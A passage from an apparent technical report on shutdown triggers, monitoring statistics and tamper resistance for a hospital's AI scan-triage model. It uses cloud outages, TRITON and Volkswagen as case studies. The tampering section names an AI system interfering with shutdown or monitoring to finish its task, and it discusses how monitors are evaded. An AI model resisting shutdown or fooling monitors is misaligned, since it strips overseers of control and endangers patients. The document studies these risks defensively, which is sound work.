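5. The model is therefore not safety-related, and the developer can build and change it freely.

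The hospital relies partly on the model, since its target depends on the miss rate reaching 3% only once every two years. IEC 61508 permits modest assumptions like this. For a control system not designed as safety-related, an analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. The hospital's figure is well within that limit. But TR 5469 uses an AI that changes the demand rate as its example of level C, and any update to the triage model might change that rate. A pessimistic estimate of the demand rate would allow for this.

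Detecting the failure is a bigger problem. Suppose a new portable scanner produces 5% of the critical scans, and the model misses 20% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is just under 2%, so the monitor doesn't trip, even though one in five critical patients scanned on that machine goes to the back of the queue. To catch this, the hospital would need a separate count for each scanner, with far fewer cases in each.

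TR 5469 describes a "safety cage", in which a conventional program keeps an AI's output within safe limits. This works for a robot arm with a maximum safe speed. In scan triage, however, "urgent" and "not urgent" are both acceptable outputs, and only someone who can read the scan knows which is right, so a simple monitor cannot catch errors by checking each output. The model's own confidence is little help, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor has to wait for the radiologists' readings to determine which outputs were wrong.

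Whether the fallback is safe depends mainly on staffing.

The hardest premise to defend in a cloud is that the monitor and the model do not share causes of failure. The report's example for level D is a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that separates programs running on the same machine. Either can prevent a faulty model from corrupting the monitor's memory, but the monitor will still stop if the machine loses power or the cloud account's password expires.

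The argument can succeed for one specified hazard, such as a rise in the overall miss rate. It doesn't show that the model is harmless in other respects, so the developer would have to make a new argument for each additional hazard.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists the requirements part as a project registered in May 2024. A later ISO/IEC entry gives 11 April 2026 as the date when comments closed on a committee draft of the examples. A committee draft still has to pass another vote. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice by the British standards body BSI, the proposed scope of the guidance part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the arrangement at the hospital. Developers of class II software may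 have to wait for TS 22440 before they can use the draft third edition of IEC 61508.

### Cloud outages as common causes

If the monitor and the model run in the same cloud *region* (a group of data centres in one area) under one account, they also share an identity service and a control plane. The identity service checks who may do what, and the control plane carries out commands to start, change and stop machines.

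Some shared parts serve many regions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles permission changes for all its commercial regions through a single control plane in Northern Virginia. If a hospital in Frankfurt tried to stop the model by deleting the model's permissions, the command would depend on computers in Virginia.

AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us east 1* recommends *static stability*, which means designing systems to keep running unchanged when something they depend on fails. This is good advice for most customers, but it works against a shutdown function, because stopping a machine is a change. A hosted model normally keeps running when the control plane fails, whereas a shutdown valve in a plant often has a spring that closes it when the power fails.

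This happened on a large scale on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, an error left the database's address record in Northern Virginia empty. Machines that were already running stayed healthy, so a triage model there would probably have gone on scoring scans unless it used the database itself. Most of the ways to stop it were impaired:

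| Way to stop the scores | What it needs | During the outage (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator signs in and stops the machine | AWS sign-in | Many sign-ins failed from 11:51 pm to 1:25 am |
| The monitor sends a stop command | Temporary credentials | Errors and delays from 11:51 pm to 1:19 am and from 8:31 to 9:59 am |
| The control plane carries out either command | A management link to the physical server | Links lapsed gradually from 11:48 pm, and AWS had restored all of them by 5:28 am |
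| The hospital asks AWS for help | A support case | Unavailable from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| The hospital's worklist ignores the scores | The hospital's own software | Unaffected |

AWS explains that a server whose link had lapsed needed a new one before its machines could change state. Stopping a machine changes its state, so a stop command on those servers would probably have failed or waited, though AWS doesn't mention failed stop commands.

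The software that failed was designed to be redundant. AWS ran three copies "fully independently" in separate zones. One copy, slowed by retries, wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. A second copy then deleted the old set as outdated, which removed every address. None of the copies could repair the records after that, so engineers had to fix them by hand. Like the two guidance computers on the Ariane 5, the copies were physically separate but ran the same program.

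An outage at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, affected stop commands on 2 February 2026. According to Azure (2026), an automatic security measure blocked storage that virtual machines need when customers start or change them. Control plane operations failed in multiple regions for about six and a half hours. Microsoft's notice that evening listed "stop" among the affected operations. Starburst, a data company that uses Azure, quoted the notice on its status page, *Several Galaxy accounts are having issues to start clusters on Azure* (2026).

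The recovery then caused a second failure. A surge of retried requests overloaded the East US service that gives programs their credentials, and automatic rerouting spread the overload to West US. If a hospital had put its model in one of these regions and its monitor in the other, both could have been unable to get new credentials at the same time. Azure concluded that customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the impact. Five days later, a power failure in West US delayed performance data and left gaps in alerts. An outage can therefore disable the measurement as well as the stop command.

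Running a shutdown function in more regions doesn't necessarily make it independent. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of an outage on 12 June 2025. Google had installed new code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a later policy change triggered it, and that policy data was global. The *Incident Review* from GitLab, a software company that depends on Google's cloud, lists the identity service and virtual machines among the services affected in all regions.

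These events are frequent enough to affect the reliability calculation. AWS, which publishes summaries of only its most serious disruptions, lists five for Northern Virginia between November 2020 and October 2025, or about one a year. If each blocked stop commands for six hours, the probability that the shutdown is unavailable at any given time would be about 0.0007. That is more than the 0.00046 calculated for two channels with a β of 10%. Adding the two probabilities gives about 0.0011, which lowers the two channels from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

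For the 3% rule, though, a six-hour delay does little harm, because the 20 extra misses a month are about one every 36 hours. A long outage matters more for a hazard that develops within minutes. Shared faults that nobody notices, such as an expired password that both channels use, are a greater concern for the hospital because they can last until the next test. A channel that ends in the hospital's own worklist software removes many of these faults, provided its data and decision program also stay outside the host's cloud.

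### A monitor from the same model family

Radiologists' reports take time to arrive, so the developer might offer a second AI model that reads each scan immediately and flags those the triage model missed. Under TR 5469, the designer may use an AI monitor but should justify it by its independence from the main system. TR 5469 recommends diversity between redundant AI components, such as different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. If the developer built both models from the same base model, they may have little of this diversity.

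The hospital can measure how often the monitor and the triage model miss the same scans. Suppose that, of 10,000 critical scans, the triage model misses 100 and the monitor misses 1,000. If their errors were unrelated, the monitor would miss about 10 of the triage model's 100. If it misses 60 instead, it catches only 40% of the triage model's errors, even though it recognises 90% of critical scans overall. When the true miss rate reaches 3%, the monitor reports 1.2%, and the service keeps running.

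The hospital could correct for this by lowering the limit from 3% to 1.2%, but that works only while the overlap stays the same. If a new scanner produces images that confuse both models, the triage model misses more scans and the monitor catches a smaller share of them. The reported rate might then hardly change even as the actual rate rises.

TR 5469 also suggests training a simpler network on the main model's output and using it, with labelled data, to predict how far to trust that output. This method has a similar weakness, because without the labelled data the network would only imitate the triage model and would learn its mistakes too.

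An AI monitor that can order a shutdown is also harder to approve, because it is at level A. A monitor from the same family can still give an early warning that prompts a radiologist to look. It should count as a second channel only if tests on varied scans, including those from new equipment, show that the errors rarely coincide.

### A monitor run by the company that earns from the service

If the developer runs the monitor, it has to make judgements that affect its own revenue, even without deliberate tampering. For example, the model might miss 32 of 1,000 critical scans in a month, a rate of 3.2%. The developer reviews the misses and decides that five were borderline, not critical. The rate falls to 27 out of 995, or 2.7%, and the service keeps running. Each of the five decisions may be defensible, but a company that loses money from a shutdown is more likely to look for borderline cases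 among the misses than among the scans the model got right.

The operator of a service may also have to decide whether to switch off its safeguards. During the October 2025 AWS outage, working equipment began to fail automatic health checks and was automatically removed from service, which reduced capacity. AWS engineers disabled the automatic removal for about four and a half hours, which ended the connection errors it had caused. This was probably the right decision, but AWS ran both the service and the safeguard, and made the decision alone. IEC expects the operator of a safety function to put other measures in place while the function is out of use, and to keep checking those measures.

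Plant owners also profit from the processes that their shutdown systems interrupt, and IEC 61511 doesn't forbid them to run those systems. Letting the developer run the monitor is also practical, because it knows the model best and can repair the software quickly, while many hospitals have nobody who could. The developer could therefore operate the program while the hospital controls the judgements. The hospital's radiologists would decide what counts as a critical finding before seeing how the model scored it. The hospital would keep its own copy of the counts, so an outside assessor could recalculate the rate and compare it with the figure the developer reported. The hospital would also have to approve any change to the 3% limit. Lundteigen notes that changing such a limit in a plant may require engineers to revisit the original risk assessment.

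## Performance triggers: what is measured and when it trips

A *performance trigger* is a rule that a service must shut down when one of its measured statistics crosses a set limit. A programmer could not build the hospital's shutdown function from the rule "stop at a 3% miss rate" alone, because it leaves out who decides whether a scan was critical, how many scans to count before calculating the rate, and whether one bad week is enough to stop the service. The hospital has to make five choices to define its trigger.

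| Choice | Triage example | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of critical scans that the model scored as not urgent | Longest wait of any critical scan |
| Source of truth | The radiologist's signed report | A second radiologist's reading of a random sample |
| Limit | 3% | 2%, with more false trips |
| Time window | The last 1,000 critical scans | All critical scans since the last model update |
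| Action | The scores stop and the queue returns to order of arrival | The scores stop for one scanner only |

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) made similar choices for software that detects pedestrians. Their rule required a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. If the software broke the rule, the car could stop, hand over to a simpler backup or slow down. Nobody confirmed where the pedestrians were while the car was moving, so the rule relied on the detector's own confidence and on whether the detector suddenly lost a pedestrian it was tracking.

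For the hospital, a shorter measurement window gives faster results but more false shutdowns. With 1,000 critical scans a month, about 100 arrive in three days. A healthy service misses one of them on average, but by chance it misses three or more in about 8% of batches. A trigger that tripped whenever a batch's miss rate reached 3% would therefore shut down a healthy service nine or ten times a year. A batch of 1,000 scans almost never causes a false trip, but the hospital then waits a month for each result. Even then, if the true miss rate is exactly 3%, the service reaches the 30 misses needed to trip the trigger only about half the time.

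*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trade-off in monitors for aerial and satellite images. Monitors with larger windows generally detected more shifts, although the gain varied between models and methods. They were also slower, because they had to collect and process more images.

### Direct measures and proxies

The miss rate measures performance directly by comparing the model's scores with confirmed outcomes. The hospital learns of a miss only when a radiologist opens the scan, whereas a stock exchange already knows the price and can halt trading as soon as it falls too far. Missed scans are at the back of the queue and their reports arrive last, so a rate computed from today's reports is too low. The monitor should group scans by the day the hospital took them and compute each group's rate only after radiologists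 have read the whole group.

Confirmation also takes expert labour. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a paper on software that looks for bleeding in the brain, says current monitoring is retrospective and depends on laborious labelling by radiologists. If the hospital's radiologists read a random 5% of scans instead of all of them, they would confirm 50 critical scans a month instead of 1,000, and any test of the miss rate would take 20 times as long.

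A proxy is a quantity that tends to change when performance does and that the hospital can measure sooner. One proxy is *input drift*, a change in the images. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested this on chest X-rays by reducing each image to numbers and flagging unusual images, most of which had quality problems that staff could correct. A monitor like this could detect a new scanner on its first day, but not whether the model read the new images badly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the observed change on older data with known labels and measuring the model there. To reproduce it, engineers must know whether the patients changed or the data pipeline broke, and the two can look alike.

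The model's outputs are another proxy. FAMOS tracked how often two commercial products reported each finding, and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds. That threshold would be far too coarse for the hospital. If 5% of scans are critical, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3% lowers the share of scans correctly marked urgent from 4.95% to 4.85%. A few extra false alarms would hide that drop. The model's confidence can give an earlier hint, but not when the model is confidently wrong.

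Agreement between radiologists and the model can rise without the model improving, although it seems a more direct measure of accuracy. In FAMOS, four readers at each of two sites accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other, although the vendors had not updated their products. The researchers suspected automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. If this happened at a hospital, a trigger based on agreement would become less sensitive as staff got used to the tool.

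User complaints are easy to collect but incomplete. According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, users report few adverse events with medical devices, so hospitals can't rely on these reports alone. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a more organised system at the Mayo Clinic, which monitors 17 of its own imaging algorithms. Software alerts staff when an algorithm crashes or runs out of memory, but if the algorithm finishes and produces a wrong result, a person has to notice and file a ticket. Weekly counts also showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans, in one case because someone had changed the description attached to the images.

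A change in a proxy metric is a good reason to check the labelled cases early, but a weak reason to shut the service down unless it shows that the measurement itself has stopped working.

### Wald's test on the miss rate

The hospital can check the results after every scan instead of waiting for a full batch. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a way to do this, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which stops as soon as there is enough evidence. The test compares how likely the results would be at a 3% miss rate with how likely they would be at 1%. It uses the logarithm of that ratio, so each new scan adds to a running score or subtracts from it.

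1. The hospital chooses the risks it will accept. Here they are a false trip in 1 of 1,000 tests when the rate is 1%, and a missed trip in 1 of 100 tests when it is 3%.
2. The score starts at zero. A miss is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each miss adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10.
3. A critical scan that the model caught is slightly less likely at 3%, so it subtracts ln(0.99/0.97), or 0.0204. About 54 caught scans cancel one miss.
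4. If the score reaches ln(0.99/0.001), or 6.90, the service stops.
5. If the score falls to ln(0.01/0.999), or −4.60, the test ends and the hospital treats the rate as 1%. Between the two limits, counting continues.

The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change per scan. *AgentAssay* (2026) derives this formula for testing AI agents whose results vary from run to run. At a true miss rate of 3%, it gives:

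average change per scan = 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.01316

average final score ≈ 0.99 × 6.90 − 0.01 × 4.60 ≈ 6.78

average number of scans ≈ 6.78 / 0.01316 ≈ 515

At 100 confirmed critical scans a day, that takes about five days. The model misses about 15 scans instead of five, so ten extra patients go to the back of the queue before the service stops. The hospital network in the example has only 1,000 critical scans a month, so the test would take just over two weeks. The network would still have ten extra misses, because the test needs the same number of cases regardless of how fast they arrive. Three such networks could pool their counts and finish the test in about five days, with the ten extra misses spread among them.

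A test with a fixed number of scans and the same two risks would need about 1,300, so Wald's method saves roughly 60% on average, which is typical. For tests with equal risks of both errors, *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) finds that the average saving grows as the permitted risks shrink, up to a maximum of 75%.

Hospitals have used this test on people as well as on software. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of it to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, looking for hospitals where the odds of death were at least double the expected level after adjusting for how ill the patients were. It flagged three hospitals for excess deaths in a total of six yearly results, while the state's own reports listed five, at two hospitals. The researchers accepted a 1 in 20 risk of a false alarm, which is reasonable for starting an inquiry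 but much too high for stopping a service without one.

The method needs fewer scans when the model gets much worse. If the miss rate jumps to 10%, the average falls to about 75 scans. At 2%, halfway between the two rates, the test takes about 1,350 scans on average and ends in a shutdown just over 60% of the time. The hospital has to decide whether either outcome is acceptable at 2%, because the two stated risks do not cover that rate.

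The calculation also assumes that misses are independent and that nobody has falsified the reports. If one faulty scanner produces six misses in a morning, the score rises by 6.6, almost enough to shut off scoring for every scanner. A trip caused this way would be false if the hospital wanted to guard only against a general decline, but not if it also wanted to guard against one bad scanner.

### From a single test to continuous monitoring

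The hospital has to keep watching after a single test ends, so it could start a new test each time the last one clears the service. While the rate stays at 1%, each test takes about 500 scans, which makes some 24 tests a year. With a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false trip in each test, the hospital would expect one about every 40 years. The weakness is that a rise in the rate partway through a test can take longer to detect. If the score is already at −4, the new misses must first bring it back to zero.

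Ordinary significance tests are much less suited to repeated use. If the hospital tested each week's scans separately with a 5% false-alarm risk each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the same problem affects tests that stop when the data look convincing, and describes *anytime-valid* tests, whose error guarantee holds no matter when someone checks the data or stops the test.

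These tests work like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, scan after scan, that the miss rate is above 1%. If the rate is 1% or less, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000. Wald's score is the logarithm of the money held by one such gambler, whose total triples with each miss and shrinks by about 2% with each caught scan. Stopping the service at 1,000 units, or a score of 6.91, therefore limits the risk of a false trip to 1 in 1,000 over the life of the service.

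After a good year, though, this gambler would be too slow to detect a rise in misses. Over 12,000 scans at a 1% miss rate, the score would fall to about −110. If the rate then rose to 3%, it would take about 8,900 more scans, or nine months, for the score to reach the limit.

The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this scan)

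*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, explains that a decline then shows up quickly even after a run of good outcomes. For the triage service with a limit of 6.90, the average delay at a 3% miss rate is roughly 480 scans, with about ten extra misses. But CUSUM has no lifetime guarantee against false trips, and given enough time it will produce one. At a steady 1% miss rate, this would happen about every 12 years. Raising the limit to 9.2 would make false trips about ten times rarer and add around 175 scans to the delay.

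Experiments show a similar trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for differences between patient groups, introduced a shift halfway through each of 48 runs. The lowest CUSUM limit detected 41 of the shifts, after an average of 1.5 time windows, but caused false alarms in 11 runs. The highest limit caused false alarms in only three runs, but it detected 38 shifts and the average delay nearly doubled. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM on a detector's sensitivity and reported few false alarms and a short delay, but the drops were sharp and permanent, which are the easiest kind to detect.

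Researchers are also trying to shorten the delay while keeping the lifetime guarantee. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) varied how long a model worked normally before its data changed. With the proposed detector, the delay on artificial data grew by only about two to four rounds each time the normal period became 2.7 times longer. Most methods kept their false-alarm rate below the 5% target, but one older method reached 10% in some image tests.

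### Detecting harmful drift with few or no labels

The 515-scan figure depends on having a label for every critical scan, but many services get labels for only a small share of cases. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model could guess the missing labels. The monitor uses the few true labels to estimate the average error in those guesses and corrects for it.

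In one experiment, a model classified small photographs while the researchers gradually added visual noise. At each step the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true error passed the limit at step 600. A method that used only the labelled images raised an alarm at about step 800. The combined method, which also used the unlabelled images, raised one at about step 760, cutting the delay by about a fifth. A third method, which used no labels, had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment.

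The results were similar for a language model that answered questions. The error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using labels alone did so at about step 530. Using stronger models to guess the labels shortened the delay further.

The hospital would find two features of this design hard to accept. Most of the tests allowed a 25% risk of ever raising a false alarm, 250 times the risk in Wald's test above, and a stricter limit would make the monitor slower to detect a real decline. The monitor also tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a good record makes a recent decline slower to show. If the triage model missed 1% of critical scans for a year and then 5%, the average would take another year to reach 3%.

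Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, used no labels at all after deployment. Their method draws many slightly different versions of the model's final layer and counts how often their answers differ from the model's own. If the versions disagree more on new cases than they did on familiar ones, the monitor raises an alarm. With the false-alarm level set at 10%, it detected known declines at these average rates:

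| Data | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A new set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

These samples are very small, and the result for the slides is impressive. But on the heart disease records the detection rate varied widely between repeated runs, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is noisier than competing methods. They also tested it on real hospital records, with a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The records changed over the years while the model's accuracy barely did, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm, whereas one that only looked for changed inputs could have raised many.

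The 10% level applies to each batch, so a hospital that ran this test weekly would expect about five false trips a year. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data changed, which nobody can confirm without labels. The method is therefore suitable for deciding when radiologists should check more cases. In a working trigger, an alarm from the label-free monitor could prompt extra readings, and the service would stop only if the confirmed miss rate crossed its limit.

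### Missed trips in the reliability calculation

The earlier reliability target, PFDavg, allowed the hospital's function to fail on at most one demand in 200. The calculation counted broken connections and failed components, but a trigger can also miss a real decline while every part works. The two probabilities roughly add:

total failure probability ≈ probability that the chain is broken + probability that a working trigger misses the decline

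With monthly tests, the three-part chain had a failure probability of about 0.0011. Wald's test as set up above adds a 0.01 probability of a missed trip, for a total of about 0.011. SIL 2 requires a figure below 0.01, so the missed-trip risk alone rules it out. The function drops to SIL 1 and also misses the hospital's target of 0.005.

This looks easy to fix by cutting the missed-trip risk to 1 in 1,000. The average test at a 3% rate then grows only from 515 scans to about 524. The total falls to 0.0021, back within SIL 2. The main drawback is that the hospital needs about 750 scans to clear a healthy service instead of 500.

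But under continuous monitoring a missed trip usually becomes a late one, because further misses keep raising the score. The useful measure is then the probability that the service is still running after a given deadline. With the CUSUM limit of 6.90, roughly one episode in 20 would last beyond 1,000 scans, which is a month at this hospital. That is ten times the hospital's allowance. With a two-month deadline, the probability falls to about one in 1,000, but up to 40 extra patients could have waited too long by then. Pooling data from three networks would bring the 1,000th scan forward to about the tenth day. For this hazard, sharing data probably improves reliability more than buying better hardware.

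Some safety engineers would object to adding the two probabilities. Car makers treat them separately. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. On this view, a trigger that misses a decline because of an unlucky sample has reached a performance limit rather than failed, so its misses don't belong in a SIL calculation.

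Yang and Wang's experiment shows how much can depend on this classification. Their pedestrian monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated driving scenes. In 100 difficult ones, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times and the monitor caught 29. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the monitor's rule did not cover. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification, not a failure of the monitor. They are right, and the distinction helps engineers find what to repair, but the car still drives towards the pedestrian. The monitor missed two of the 31 violations, or about 6%, and with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 20%.

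The distinction helps the hospital assign work, because a broken connection needs maintenance and a sampling error needs a larger sample. It doesn't reduce the risk to patients, however, and ISO 21448 itself expects car makers to reduce the risk from performance limits to an acceptable level. The hospital could borrow that idea, though the standard is for road vehicles and would not bind it. A supplier that quoted only the 0.0011 could truthfully claim SIL 2 for a trigger that is often a month late. If the hospital keeps the missed-trip probability out of the SIL, it should therefore state that probability next to the SIL and check that the two together meet the tolerable risk.

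### Why capability limits are harder to automate

Part of a capability limit is easy to automate. A short program can stop the triage service as soon as it returns anything other than one urgency score per scan. The program only needs access to the outputs, and whether it has that access depends on the hosting arrangement.

Such a program can't detect an unused ability. If an update left the triage model able to write complete radiology reports, the hospital's software would still request only a score. Someone would have to run an evaluation, a set of tasks designed to bring the ability out. The developer might evaluate each version once. With monthly updates, that would give the trigger 12 readings a year, compared with 12,000 confirmed scans.

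Testers could still use Wald's test to decide how many tasks to include in one evaluation, but it can't make up for tasks that fail to draw out the ability. A low score may mean that the model can't do something or that the testers asked in the wrong way, and repeating the same questions won't show which. Users may also find a better way of asking, or connect the model to new software, long after the evaluation. The model can then do more in practice without any update that would prompt a new test.

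A high score is hard to act on automatically as well. A score of 70% on a report-writing test has no direct meaning for patients, as a 3% miss rate does, so somebody has to judge whether the ability is dangerous in this service. Until then, a program can enforce the simpler condition that no version runs unless it has passed a current evaluation. The service then defaults to the safe state when a test is late or missing, but this condition won't stop a version that passed a poor test.

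## How a trigger is protected against tampering

A trigger has *tamper resistance* if nobody can change its measurement, limit, decision or shutdown action without authorization, or if any unauthorized change is detected and leads to the safe state. Tamper resistance is separate from reliability, since the hospital's trigger could pass every drill and still fail because someone had edited the limit.

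PFDavg doesn't cover tampering, because it treats breakdowns and demands as unrelated. A random fault is as likely in a good month as in a bad one, which is why the hospital could multiply its demand rate by its failure probability. Tampering is different because people choose when to do it. The developer has no reason to raise the limit while the model misses 1% of critical scans, but would be tempted to as the rate nears 3%, which is when the hospital needs the shutdown. If the developer raised the limit on one such occasion in ten, the probability of failure on demand would be at least 0.1, or 20 times the hospital's allowance, however good the equipment was.

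The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the hospital cannot look up the real one. Cusimano and Gale (2018) point out in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* that engineers have no database of how often cyber events occur.

Daily drills are less useful against tampering than against accidental faults, because someone could disable the shutdown after one drill and restore it before the next.

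### Who might tamper, and why

| Who | Possible reason | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | A shutdown costs revenue and reputation | The model, and the monitor if the developer runs it |
| The hospital's staff | The department is short of radiologists and wants the sorted list | The reports and the worklist |
| The host's staff | The host loses a paying workload | Machines, permissions and network links |
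| An attacker who wants the service to run | A sabotaged model does more harm if nothing stops it | Whatever the attacker can break into |
| An attacker who wants the service to stop | Extortion or disruption | The same, plus any signal that the service needs |
| The AI system | Shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task | Any tools and permissions that people have given it |

Several of the people who might tamper with a trigger have valid passwords. Cusimano and Gale write that authorised users account for a significant proportion of attacks on industrial control systems, and that contractors often have high levels of privilege. In a hospital, the person most likely to tamper with the trigger is probably a well-meaning employee who switches off the monitor to get through a busy night.

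In tests, some AI models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring. A triage model that can only return a score has little opportunity to do so, but the developer might also use an AI agent to maintain the monitoring software. That agent should not have permission to change the limit or the shutdown action.

### TRITON and the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant

In 2017, attackers installed malware known as TRITON on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers perform the decision step in the plant's shutdown system. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) names the plant in its title, but Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues write in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that no third party had identified the company with confidence.

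The attackers started in the company's office network. Jeffries and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that the attackers had been there for at least a year before they reached the safety system. The plant had not properly separated that system from its other networks. The controllers have a physical key that selects their operating mode, and according to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the key was in the position that allows programming.

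At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the plant offline. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* recounts that the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The attackers had caused the shutdown by mistake. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware produced an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. NSFOCUS's *ICS Information Security Assurance Framework 8* adds that the controllers had compared the code on their redundant processors, and the check had failed.

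The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of a programmer at a Russian military research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the TRITON malware to let a plant run unsafely while it appeared to be operating normally, and that the malware caused two emergency shutdowns. If it had worked as designed, it could have left the plant running with no effective shutdown.

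The attackers used the malware in June and again in August. Jeffries and colleagues report that the plant's safety system support did not at first recognise the failures as an attack, and that the company consulted security specialists only after repeated failures. E&E News reports that the plant then stayed down for more than a week. The FBI says the attackers later returned to a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

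The controllers stopped the plant when their own code failed a check, so the safe state worked even though nobody had planned for this particular attack. A hospital could copy this by having its worklist software ignore the scores whenever the monitor's program differs from the approved version. However, comparing copies does not catch an alteration that changes every copy in the same way.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

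Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests without tampering with the measuring instruments, which recorded the cars' emissions correctly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with such software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

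The software could do this because the test was predictable. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation, which lists the software's inputs as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. These inputs closely matched the conditions of the official test.

More testing of the same kind didn't help. According to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015), neither the manufacturers' tests on cars already in use nor the agency's own checks had shown the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road (Krisher and Daly, Associated Press, 2015). By then Volkswagen had used the software to deceive the agency for seven years (Daly and Krisher, 2015).

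A week after the notice of violation, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The agency did not say what the extra tests would be. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

The hospital's drills could have the same weakness. If a tester always sends the same 100 scans at 3 am, from an account called "test" and with invented patient names, the developer's software could easily distinguish them from real scans. An engineer with no intent to cheat might route test traffic to a separate machine to keep it out of the billing records, then forget to update the model on that machine. The drills would continue to pass while patients' scans went to a different version of the model.

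### Defences from the data to the shutdown action

Both the selection of test cases and the record of outcomes need protection. The hospital should measure performance on ordinary patients' scans, and choose which ones to audit only after the model has scored them. The developer then can't know in advance which scans the auditor will check, and the model can't treat them differently. The radiologists' reports, which supply the outcomes, should go from the hospital's archive to the monitor without passing through the developer, to prevent anyone from altering them.

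A random audit is good at finding a persistent practice but may miss a single incident. Suppose someone reclassifies five missed cases a month as not critical. The hospital has kept its original list of about 1,000 critical scans, and an outside radiologist rechecks a random 10% of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the practice continues for six months, the chance rises to 96%. The hospital should also compare every reclassified case with the original list, which would find all five in the first month. The random sample is still useful for finding cases that radiologists originally misread or recorded wrongly.

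Someone could also change the *statistic*, the formula that turns the data into a rate, without changing the data. If 5% of scans are critical, the hospital's 1,000 critical scans a month come from 20,000 scans in total. Thirty misses are then 3% of critical scans but only 0.15% of all scans. Someone could report the second figure as "the miss rate" and every number in the report would still be accurate. The hospital can prevent this by writing the formula into the trigger's specification, so that an outside assessor uses that formula to recalculate the rate.

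Protecting a trigger against tampering requires records that nobody can secretly rewrite. In a signed append-only log, people can add entries but not change them. Each entry contains a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering one entry breaks the link to every later one. A digital signature shows whose key signed each entry. Whoever holds the key could still write a new log or delete the last few entries, and the result would look valid. The monitor could therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day, so that any replacement log would have to match fingerprints its author cannot change. The log doesn't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it, so the hospital still needs the audits.

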